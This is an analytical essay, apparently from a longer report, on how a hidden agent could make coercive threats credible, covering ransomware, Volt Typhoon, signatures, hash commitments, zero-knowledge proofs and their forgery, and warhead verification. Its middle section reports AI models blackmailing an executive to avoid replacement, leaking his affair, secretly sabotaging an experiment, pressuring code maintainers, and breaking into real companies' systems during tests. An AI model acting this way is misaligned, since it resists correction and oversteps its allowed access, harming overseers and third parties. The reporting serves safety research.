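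Because data is easy to copy, a real thief can easily provide a sample to prove that it has the data, but it can't prove that it has no other copies. A target that pays therefore has little reason to trust a promise to delete the data. PowerSchool, an American company that keeps records for schools, paid a ransom after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that was supposed to show the thief deleting the data. In May 2025, several school districts received new demands backed by the same data. When British police and their partners took over the systems of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found files belonging to victims who had already paid.

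### Why a foothold is harder to prove

A sender's access to a power company's network is harder to prove, because a description of the network that convinced the company's engineers would also show them which machines to examine. A vague description would be safer for the sender, but someone bluffing could write one too. Cryptographic methods can show that an exploit exists without revealing it, but they wouldn't show that the sender has access to a particular network.

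Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan considered the same difficulty for states in their 2017 article *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*. They concluded that cyber operations alone are a limited tool of coercion, though they can be useful alongside a state's other forms of power. A state can back up a vague cyber threat with sanctions or an army, but a hidden agent that has only access to computer systems must rely on that access to make its threat credible.

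*Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a 2017 paper by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, examines the most dangerous version of this problem, in which a state has secretly sabotaged an enemy's nuclear command system. Like the owner of CANOPY WING, the state must choose whether to reveal what it can do. If it keeps quiet, the enemy still trusts its own deterrent and sees no reason to back down, so both sides may enter a crisis overconfident.

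The best-known recent case of hackers keeping access to networks became public because defenders found it. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese state, had got into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war, partly because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denied involvement.

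*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks about the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Most of the Americans present took these as an indirect admission and a warning about Taiwan. If they were right, China didn't have to prove it had access, because American investigators had already concluded that it did. But by then the investigators also knew a good deal about how to find the intruders.

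The case also shows that intruders can have access without being able to cause physical damage. The agencies described intruders in ordinary office networks who were preparing to reach the separate systems that run pumps and switches. Volt Typhoon had access to a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days. The security firm Dragos found that the group had taken information about how the utility operated its equipment. The utility then changed the layout of its network to make that information less useful. Quoting the stolen files today would prove that someone once had access to the network, but not that they still had it or could turn anything off.

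In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers restored power within hours, largely by operating equipment by hand. A sender that proved it could cause a blackout would still need to show that the blackout would last.

### Blackmail messages that carried their own proof

In the best-known experiments on extortion by AI models, the models' leverage was a secret rather than unauthorized access to a computer system. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulations of a company's email system. Each model played "Alex", an agent that could read all the company's email and send messages without human approval. In the main version, the researchers instructed it to serve American interests. It then found emails showing that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace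 it with a system that had different goals, and others showing that he was having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails so that honest persuasion seemed hopeless and the agent could not reach the people who could overrule Johnson.

Each model went through the scenario 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Rates were much lower for others, including GPT-4o at 15 per cent and Qwen3-235B at 9 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never used blackmail, though a small addition to the instructions raised its rate to 12 per cent.

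In a message that Anthropic published, Opus 4 told the executive that it would send details of his affair to named people unless he cancelled the shutdown. He would have needed no further proof, because he already knew the affair was real. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 only hinted at what it knew, and wrote in its reasoning that this preserved "plausible deniability". A hint might be enough for someone with a guilty conscience, but a bluffer who had guessed that an executive had something to hide could send the same hint.

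These models didn't have to prove much else. The company had set Alex up, so it already knew that Alex existed, read everyone's email and could send messages. Johnson also knew where Alex was running and could have tried to have it switched off early. A hidden agent would be much harder to switch off, but it would have to prove that it existed and had this kind of access.

Some models revealed Johnson's affair without first threatening to. In one run Sonnet 3.6 told his wife, pretending to be an automated security system, and in another Gemini 2.5 Flash told the entire staff. They were trying to distract or discredit Johnson, but this made no sense as extortion because he had nothing to gain by keeping the model running once the secret was out.

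The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the researchers repeatedly adjusted the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave and removed the harmless alternatives. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. With the threat of replacement alone, Opus 4's blackmail rate was still 86 per cent, but GPT-4.1's fell to about zero.

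The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests the experiment could understate the danger, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

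Later Claude models did much better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations. This only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across blackmail and two other tests from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, produced the same improvement.

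Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on scenarios like the test. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like scenarios. A model that passes the blackmail test may therefore have learned something fairly narrow. These results cover only Anthropic's models.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. Unlike extortion, the sabotage was meant to go unnoticed.

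They also mention a real case that came closer. An autonomous agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and the maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. It didn't need to prove that it could embarrass him, because it had already tried to.

Claude Mythos 5, the agent that invented identities in the UK AI Security Institute's test, pressured another real maintainer to approve its malicious code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the attempt failed. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

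A target can't work out a model's resolve from its abilities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on their motives, ability to cause harm and ability to evade monitoring. The product of the three scores had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models pursued harmful goals undetected in simulations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini was more prone to failure.

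### Break-ins by AI models in 2026

Several models got into real companies' systems during tests in 2026. Testers had asked them to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's computers, but the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models compromised real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. It continued even after recognising that it had reached a real system. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company unknown to the model. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

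Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini used basic techniques and stopped once it identified the companies as real. It took no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Meta said that one of its models had similarly exploited a flaw in a third party's service (*Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, Reuters, 2026). *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) attributes that incident to a mistake by Meta's testing partner.

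None of these models is known to have demanded anything. In September, Anthropic reported on its three incidents and a fourth it had found since. It said it had seen no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. It had first treated the break-ins mainly as operational failures, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that the targets were real. Such recklessness in pursuit of a task is worrying, but it is weak evidence that a model would plan an extortion.

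The incidents make a claim of access more plausible than it would have been a year earlier. Opus 4.7 could have supported such a claim by sending the company a few rows from the company's database, which the company could have checked within minutes. Gemini apparently had no comparable data to send and could only have described what it had seen. By the time Google confirmed the break-ins in September, a description from May would have been little evidence that anyone could still get in.

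A company that has detected no break-in also can't rule out such a claim. Anthropic's original report covered three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its own records of about 141,000 test runs, and that search missed the fourth incident. It later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A target could ask the major developers to make a similar search, and a match would be very strong evidence. Finding no match would be much weaker evidence if the agent was running on computers that its developer didn't know about, because the developer would have no transcripts of what it had done there.

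## Cryptographic proofs and what they can be about

An intruder with only a foothold has no evidence as safe to reveal as a few stolen records. Cryptographers have spent about forty years developing tools for convincing people while revealing very little, and these seem well suited to a hidden sender. The tools work well, but each proves a narrow statement, usually much weaker than the claim the target has to judge.

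### Signatures and the keys behind them

To sign messages, a sender generates two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. The sender's software combines the secret key with a message to make a signature, and anyone who has the public key can check it. If anyone changes even a comma in the message, the check fails.

When two messages pass the check with the same public key, the target knows that both came from someone who held the secret key. It doesn't know who that was, how many people or programs have a copy of the key, or whether either message is true. Anyone can generate a new key in a fraction of a second, so signing a first threat doesn't make it more credible. A signature becomes useful only when the target can link the key to earlier messages.

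A target also has to check what the sender signed. In May 2016 the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. A new message signed with one of Nakamoto's early keys would have been strong evidence. Wright's blog post contained a genuine signature, but readers soon found that it came from a public 2009 Bitcoin transaction, so anyone could have copied it. In 2024 an English court ruled that Wright was not Nakamoto. A target can prevent a sender from reusing an old signature by choosing the text that the sender must sign.

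All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, and in 2026 AI models made that assumption less certain. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the attack made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the American standards competition the next day. In a joint statement with Anthropic on 5 December, OpenAI reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the finished American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

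An AI good enough at mathematics to frighten a government might also be able to forge other people's signatures, so a target that relies on signatures to tell senders apart should check which scheme the sender used.

### What a hash fixes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. One widely used function, SHA-3-512, produces 512 bits, which people usually write as 128 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, a slightly different file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. Someone can therefore publish a hash today and the document next year, and any reader can recompute the hash to confirm that the document hasn't changed.

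If the document matches the hash, it existed, word for word, when the hash appeared. The match doesn't show that anything in the document is true, since a false document can be hashed too. Until the sender reveals the document, the target learns almost nothing from the hash.

Even after the reveal, the target should ask what else the sender committed to. A sender could publish 365 hashes, each of a document predicting a blackout on a different day of the year, then wait for a blackout and reveal only the document that named the right day. The prediction would look remarkable to anyone who didn't know about the other 364. A hidden sender could post the other hashes under different names, so the target may never find them.

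The largest public example of hash commitments in security is a ledger kept by Anthropic (2026). The company uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software and reports them privately to the maintainers. It can't publish the details until the maintainers have had time to fix the flaws, so it publishes hashes in the ledger instead. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026.

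Each hash covers a structured text file about one finding. The file gives the project, the type of flaw, its location in the code, a description, the steps to reproduce it and how serious Claude and an outside security firm thought it was. It also contains a hash of the code that demonstrates the flaw. Even an extra space would change the file's hash, so the company fixes the order of the fields and removes the spaces between them.

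According to Anthropic (2026), the ledger discloses each flaw in stages. Before the maintainer knows about the flaw, the public sees only the hash and a date. Once the report has gone out, the ledger also shows its status and severity. The project and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends. A reader can then usually download the original file, compute its SHA-3-512 hash and compare it with the ledger. If the outside firm has revised the severity rating since the commitment, the page shows the new rating beside the original, so the company can't quietly replace it.

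Some entries never reach that stage. Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if it retracts the finding, learns that somebody already knew of the flaw, or edits the file, which produces a new hash and a new entry. It marks an entry as a duplicate if two of its own findings are the same bug. Two descriptions of one bug have unrelated hashes, so nobody could spot the duplicate from the ledger. In the November update, three of the published totals fell, mostly because many reported findings were duplicates.

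The number of hashes is only a rough guide to the number of flaws, because a false finding can be hashed just as well as a true one. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94.2 per cent, leaving about 370 unconfirmed. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without this review, and it warns that some of these may be false.

The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider who wants proof of the date has to rely on a copy of the ledger that somebody independent saved at the time. Few people care exactly which day Anthropic found a software bug, but the date would matter a great deal if a sender claimed to have described an attack the day before it happened.

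Withdrawn hashes stay in the ledger, so readers can at least count the failed commitments, but a target would have no such record of an anonymous sender's failures. A hash is also poorly suited to extortion because the sender wants to be believed now, and the hash proves nothing until the secret is revealed.

### A proof that reveals only its conclusion

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that delay. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in 1985 as a way for one party, the prover, to convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing why.

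*Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) gives the usual definition of a zero-knowledge proof, which has three parts. Completeness means the verifier accepts true statements from an honest prover. Soundness means the verifier rejects false statements, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing about the prover's secret beyond the truth of the statement.

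A small protocol shows how all three can hold at once. Suppose a prover claims to know a secret number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The secret is 10, since 10 squared is 100, which is 77 plus 23. With numbers this small, anyone could find the answer by trial and error. Real versions use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which nobody knows a practical method unless they also know the number's prime factors. Each round goes as follows:

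1. The prover picks a fresh random number, say 5, squares it and sends the result, 25.
2. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, it asks for the random number. On tails, it asks for the random number multiplied by the secret.
3. On heads, the prover sends 5, and the verifier checks that its square is 25. On tails, the prover sends 50, and the verifier checks that 50 squared leaves the same remainder as 25 times 23. Both leave 36.

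The protocol is complete because an honest prover can always answer. It is sound because anyone who could answer both questions could divide 50 by 5 to get the secret. A prover who doesn't know the secret can therefore prepare for heads or tails but not both, and gets caught half the time. The chance of such a prover passing n rounds is (1/2)^n, or about 1 in 1,000 for 10 rounds and 1 in a million for 20.

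The verifier sees either 5, which has nothing to do with the secret, or 50, which mixes the secret with a random number that the verifier doesn't know. Neither helps it find the secret. The verifier could have produced a convincing record of the whole conversation by itself, by choosing the coin tosses first and working backwards. A recording therefore wouldn't convince anyone else, because they couldn't tell whether the two sides had arranged the conversation beforehand.

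Passing 20 rounds is very strong evidence, but only for the claim that the prover knows a certain square root. An honest prover always passes and a bluffer passes about once in a million attempts, so the likelihood ratio is about a million. That would raise the probability of a claim from 1 in 350 to about 99.97 per cent.

A prover that wants to publish a proof, or send it in a single message, can't wait for a verifier to toss coins. The standard solution is the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces the coin tosses with a hash of the prover's opening numbers. But a bluffer can retry in private, changing the opening numbers until the hash produces questions it can answer. A computer can make a million attempts quickly, so 20 rounds would be useless. Designers usually aim for a chance of about 1 in 2¹²⁸ per attempt, which is too small for retrying to help.

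The method works beyond square roots, for any statement whose evidence a computer can check reasonably quickly, including "I know an input that makes this program leak a password". Engineers now often use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. The prover runs an ordinary program on a secret input, and the zkVM produces a proof that the program gave the stated output.

### Proving a software flaw without revealing it

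Researchers who find a flaw in software have a milder version of the hidden agent's problem. Criminals can use the details if the researchers publish them, but the manufacturer may ignore a private report. *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020), from the security company Trail of Bits, proposes that researchers prove they have a working exploit without revealing it. The manufacturer would first specify exactly what counts as a successful attack.

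The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid two teams to try this in a programme called SIEVE. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes the first results. Trail of Bits worked on the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded devices, and proved that it could exploit several common types of flaw in programs for that chip. The statements ranged from 86 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes, and a desktop computer took 23 to 256 seconds to verify them. In one example, the team proved that it could open a smart lock without the key, and did not reveal how.

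The other team, led by the company Galois, took about eight minutes to convince a verifier of a known flaw in GRIT, a program that prepares images for the Game Boy Advance handheld console. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to much larger software. The system turns a public program's source code and a secret input into an enormous set of equations that have a solution only if the input triggers the flaw. It then proves in zero knowledge that the prover has a solution.

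| Program | Size (instructions) | Steps to trigger the flaw | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

Many browsers and media players use FFmpeg to handle video, and OpenSSL encrypts a large share of internet traffic. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which alarmed the industry in 2014. An attacker could send a server a short piece of text, greatly overstate its length, and ask for it back. The server would return the text along with whatever came next in its memory, which might be another user's password. Cuéllar and colleagues proved that the old version of OpenSSL leaked a password from one connection to another, without revealing that the leak involved this kind of request.

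The proof did reveal the program, its version, the type of flaw and an upper limit on the number of steps. The verifier also had to agree that the equations described a real leak. The team had added labels to OpenSSL's code marking passwords as sensitive and outgoing messages as public, and a sceptical verifier would need to read those labels before accepting that the proof showed a leak.

All three flaws were old, public and already fixed, so these experiments tested the method under easy conditions. The OpenSSL proof also required the prover and verifier to stay in contact for a day and a half on a machine with 128 processor cores, which an extortionist would be unlikely to do. Later systems produce a short proof that anyone can check offline, and in 2026 Google used one for a discovery that was still secret.

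### Google's hidden circuit

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, passports and much of the web, but a large enough quantum computer could break it. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that the computer could be about 20 times smaller than people had thought. They had designed a better quantum circuit, the sequence of operations the machine would carry out, but they didn't publish it. Two of the Google researchers explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) that they wanted others to be able to verify the estimate without getting instructions for an attack. They also worried that unsupported claims could themselves damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

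The team published the hash of the circuit and a zero-knowledge proof about it. In the proof for one of two versions, the team stated that the circuit used at most 1,175 qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations. They also stated that it correctly added two points on the curve, one step of the attack, for 9,024 test inputs.

A hash function, not the researchers, generated the test inputs from the contents of the circuit, so any change to the circuit would have produced different tests. If the circuit had given wrong answers for more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would have been at most 0.99 to the power 9,024, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. That is too small for someone to find a passing version by repeatedly adjusting a bad circuit. An error rate of 1 per cent is acceptable because it would make the whole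 attack fail at most 1 per cent of the time.

The proof covers only that one step. The full attack repeats it 28 times, each time with about 200,000 extra Toffoli gates for table lookups, for a total of about 81 million gates. Google's published limit was 90 million, and a reader can check this arithmetic without trusting anyone. Google also estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish in minutes, but that depends on hardware assumptions that no proof covers. Google had given excellent evidence that it knew how to carry out an attack, but nobody had such a machine, and nobody concluded that Google could carry one out.

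The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June, Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, on matching the hidden design (*The French have the Quantum Circuits*, 2026). Schrottenloher had noticed a multiplication technique in one of the Google team's earlier papers and worked out the rest, which he published as *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). By September, an open challenge described in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) had produced a circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates. Both figures are lower than Google's, though the projects' counting methods aren't exactly the same.

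Craig Gidney, who found the original improvement, now thinks the team should have published it openly. He pointed out that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem and tells them a solution exists, which can be the hardest thing to know. A proof also identifies someone who has the secret, so a ruthless government could beat that person until they reveal it.

A hidden agent is safer from the last of these, at least until somebody finds it, but the other two apply to it strongly. A proof that OpenSSL has a serious flaw would send every capable security team to read OpenSSL's code, and by 2026 they could search it with AI models that find such flaws quickly. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. It also describes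 a flaw affecting nearly every version of Linux since 2017, which a team found with a one-hour AI scan. A proof has to name the program even though it hides the flaw, so a target that receives a valid one should probably start looking for the flaw at once, and has a fair chance of finding it. Naming the program may therefore be enough to end a perishable capability.

Instead of publishing openly or giving a zero-knowledge proof, a claimant can withhold its method and ask to be believed. OpenAI and Anthropic did this when they announced their findings in December 2026. They could do so because both companies would suffer if the claim were false, and because the US government had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. An anonymous agent making the same announcement would have had neither advantage.

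### When a false proof passes

Two weeks after Google published its proof, a security researcher forged a proof of a better circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presents the forged proof, for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's own software accepted it, although the real circuit used almost 6 million Toffoli gates.

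The mistake was in the program that Google ran inside the zkVM to test circuits and count their gates, not in the mathematics of the proof. To save time, the program didn't check that each operation in the secret circuit had a valid code. The researcher, Keegan Ryan, found invalid codes that made the program perform an operation but skip the step that counted it. A second mistake allowed an operation to use one qubit as both input and output, which let him erase qubits in a way that a real quantum computer can't. The zkVM then correctly proved that this faulty program had reported zero gates.

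Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge the fix in a note to the second version of their paper. But no one could have told from the two proofs alone which was forged. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts.

Other researchers have found mistakes at nearly every level of these systems. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes six systems that didn't always include the public claim in the hash that replaces the verifier's coin. An attacker could therefore adjust the claim after learning the questions, and produce accepted proofs of mathematically impossible claims. In *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested six leading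 zkVMs with an automatic tool they built. It found 14 new bugs, all since fixed, but detected only 25 of 37 known bugs, so more probably remain.

One such failure cost the payments system Payy about $1.9 million in September 2026, through a forged withdrawal. Payy's developers had written their own part correctly, but the proof system underneath had a bug. Bloomberg's *Crypto Token’s 50% Wipeout Shows Magnitude of AI-Hacking Threat* describes a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that would have let an attacker create unlimited coins. Experts had missed it for more than four years before a researcher found it with Claude Opus 4.8, one day after the model's release. Zcash's founder thought it unlikely that anyone had exploited the flaw, but his colleagues had trouble confirming this because the system hides transaction details.

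A zkVM proves that a program's machine instructions ran correctly, but a compiler produces those instructions from the code a programmer writes. If the compiler mistranslates the code, even a perfect zkVM can prove the wrong thing. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, collected 88 known compiler bugs and found that 48 could cause a false output on SP1, the zkVM that Google had used. Existing programs rarely ran into these bugs by accident. But an AI agent, at a cost of about $40 per project, wrote harmless-looking changes that triggered one of them in 11 of 20 projects. In most of those 11, the program failed on a valid input, but in four it produced a wrong output that the zkVM would have certified.

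These bugs change how much a proof should move a target. On paper, a bluffer's chance of success is 1 in 2¹²⁸. If 1 bluffer in 100 can find a mistake in the software, however, the likelihood ratio can't be more than about 100, whatever the mathematics promises. A threat that started at 1 in 350 would then still probably be a bluff. The figure of 1 in 100 is a guess, and it probably depends on who is bluffing. Most human hoaxers couldn't forge a proof at all. An AI agent that could plausibly threaten a power grid would be good at finding software flaws, and that is the skill a forger needs. (A forged proof would still show that the sender was a capable hacker, which is worth knowing.)

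A target can make cheating harder by writing the test program itself, or by asking for proofs in two systems that different teams built. A dishonest sender would then have to find two unrelated mistakes, one of them in code it had not seen before. But an honest sender might also be unable to produce the second proof.

### From the program to the world

Suppose the target has verified a proof that the sender can make a certain version of OpenSSL leak passwords. The target may not run that version. If it does, its settings may block the attack, or the vulnerable server may sit behind equipment that the sender can't get past. Even with a leaked password, the sender would need to take further steps to cause a blackout. The sender could have produced the same proof without ever connecting to the target's network, so the proof is no evidence of a foothold there.

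The smart lock proof has the same gap on a smaller scale. Trail of Bits proved that an exploit would open a lock running certain software. A householder who received that proof would still need to know whether their own lock ran that software and whether anyone was outside to use the exploit.

Blockchains are the main exception. A smart contract is a program that holds money on a blockchain, and anyone can see its code and current balance. Thousands of computers run the same code, and anyone can send it instructions, so an attacker doesn't need to break into a private network. According to *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), someone can prove that a secret series of transactions would empty such a contract, and the proof guarantees that the series would work on the real system. The target would know that the capability existed, that the sender could use it and how much money was at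 risk.

Such a proof holds only for the state of the blockchain it describes, so the contract's owners could make it obsolete by moving the money or, if the contract allows it, pausing withdrawals. The sender's motive would also be unclear, because a sender who could take the money has little reason to ask for it. The harm could reach billions of dollars, but it would be financial.

Mathematics can also establish possession of stolen information. A company that suspects a bluff can choose a random number and ask the sender for the hash of that number followed by the whole stolen file. The company has the original, so it can compute the hash itself and check the reply. The sender couldn't have prepared the answer in advance, so a correct reply shows that the sender, or somebody helping it, had every byte of the file after the company asked.

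A zero-knowledge proof cannot show that a physical weapon exists. It needs a statement that a computer can check by calculation from secret numbers the sender supplies, such as "this input makes this program leak a password." If the claim were that a warehouse holds a working bomb, the sender could supply the same numbers whether or not the bomb was there, so even a flawless proof would be no evidence that the bomb exists (a likelihood ratio of 1).

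A sender could prove in zero knowledge, much as Google did with its claim about a circuit, that it had a design which performed well in some public simulation. The target would learn that the design existed, but would still have to decide whether the simulation matched reality and whether anyone had built the object. For many dangerous objects, no public program predicts real-world behavior well enough for its results to be strong evidence.

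Trusted devices can narrow the gap a little. Some cameras sign the photographs they take, and one program that Tan and colleagues tested checks a camera's signature and proves that an edited picture came from the signed original. The proof connects the picture to a key inside a camera, but it doesn't show that the scene was genuine, since somebody could have pointed the camera at a screen or a model. A photograph of a sealed container also doesn't show what is in it. The evidence about the physical world comes from the camera and is only as good as the target's reasons for believing that nobody tampered with the camera or staged the scene.

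A signed laboratory record would have the same weakness. If a known company's instrument had measured a sample and signed the result, a sender could prove facts about that result without revealing all of it. The target would still have to trust the company, the security of its key and whoever put the sample in the machine. The target could also ask the company who the customer was, which could expose a hidden sender. Physicists who study nuclear warhead inspection have looked for a more direct way to prove something about an object while keeping its design secret, but their methods begin with the owner and the inspector in the same room as the warhead.

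## Proofs about physical objects

A state that agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead has to convince inspectors that the warhead is real. Otherwise it could destroy a dummy and keep the real one. A sender who claims to have a bomb also has to pass a test that a fake would fail. But the state wants to keep the warhead's design secret. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026), nuclear states fear that sharing such details would weaken their deterrent, and many people argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it.

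Engineers first tried to solve this with "information barriers", computers that measure a warhead and show the inspectors only a green or red light. The owner has to trust the computer not to leak, and the inspectors have to trust that it doesn't show green for everything. Zero-knowledge methods let inspectors compare two warheads without recording what either looks like.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

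*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two small bags with the same number of marbles in each, and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If each bag held 40 and each bucket held 700, he finds 740 in both. He can't work out how many came from the bags because he doesn't know how many were in the buckets before. If Alice rigs one pair to hide a difference between the bags, there is only a 1 in 10 chance that Bob leaves that pair unchecked.

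Their later paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), applies this to images made by firing neutrons through a warhead. The detectors are tubes of clear gel containing droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, so people can read a tube by counting its bubbles, and the tube has no electronics to tamper with.

Before the inspection, the owner exposes each tube to neutrons to give it the complement of the expected image. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 bubbles, and a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 300 at a certain spot. The tube for that spot then starts with 700. The inspection goes as follows:

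1. The owner privately prepares one set of tubes for a reference warhead, which the inspectors already accept as genuine, and another for the warhead under test.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which warhead.
3. The owner fires the agreed number of neutrons at each warhead, while both sides monitor the source.
4. Both sides count the bubbles. If the warheads match, every tube has about 1,000.

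The inspector sees a flat result that anyone could have predicted. The counts vary by chance, typically by about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000), but they would vary just as much without a warhead there.

The random choice in step 2 catches a cheat. An owner with a fake warhead can prepare a set of tubes that makes the fake look flat. The trick works if the inspector puts that set behind the fake. If the inspector puts it behind the reference warhead instead, both results show a pattern. The owner has a 1/2 chance of passing one round and a 1/32 chance, or about 3 per cent, of passing five. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) puts the inspector's confidence after the fifth round at 95 per cent.

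That calculation assumes that the inspector always notices a mismatch. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) allows for mistakes and for more objects. Suppose an owner presents nine fakes and one genuine reference, with nine sets of tubes made for the fakes and one made for the reference. By chance, the inspector gives the reference its own set 1 time in 10. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the measurement might miss 10 per cent of the time. The owner's chance of passing is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. Three independent rounds would reduce this to about 0.7 per cent.

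Unlike software, inspectors can't repeat such a test a million times. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015). They estimate that each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and doubt that anyone could make many more than a few tens of them per object.

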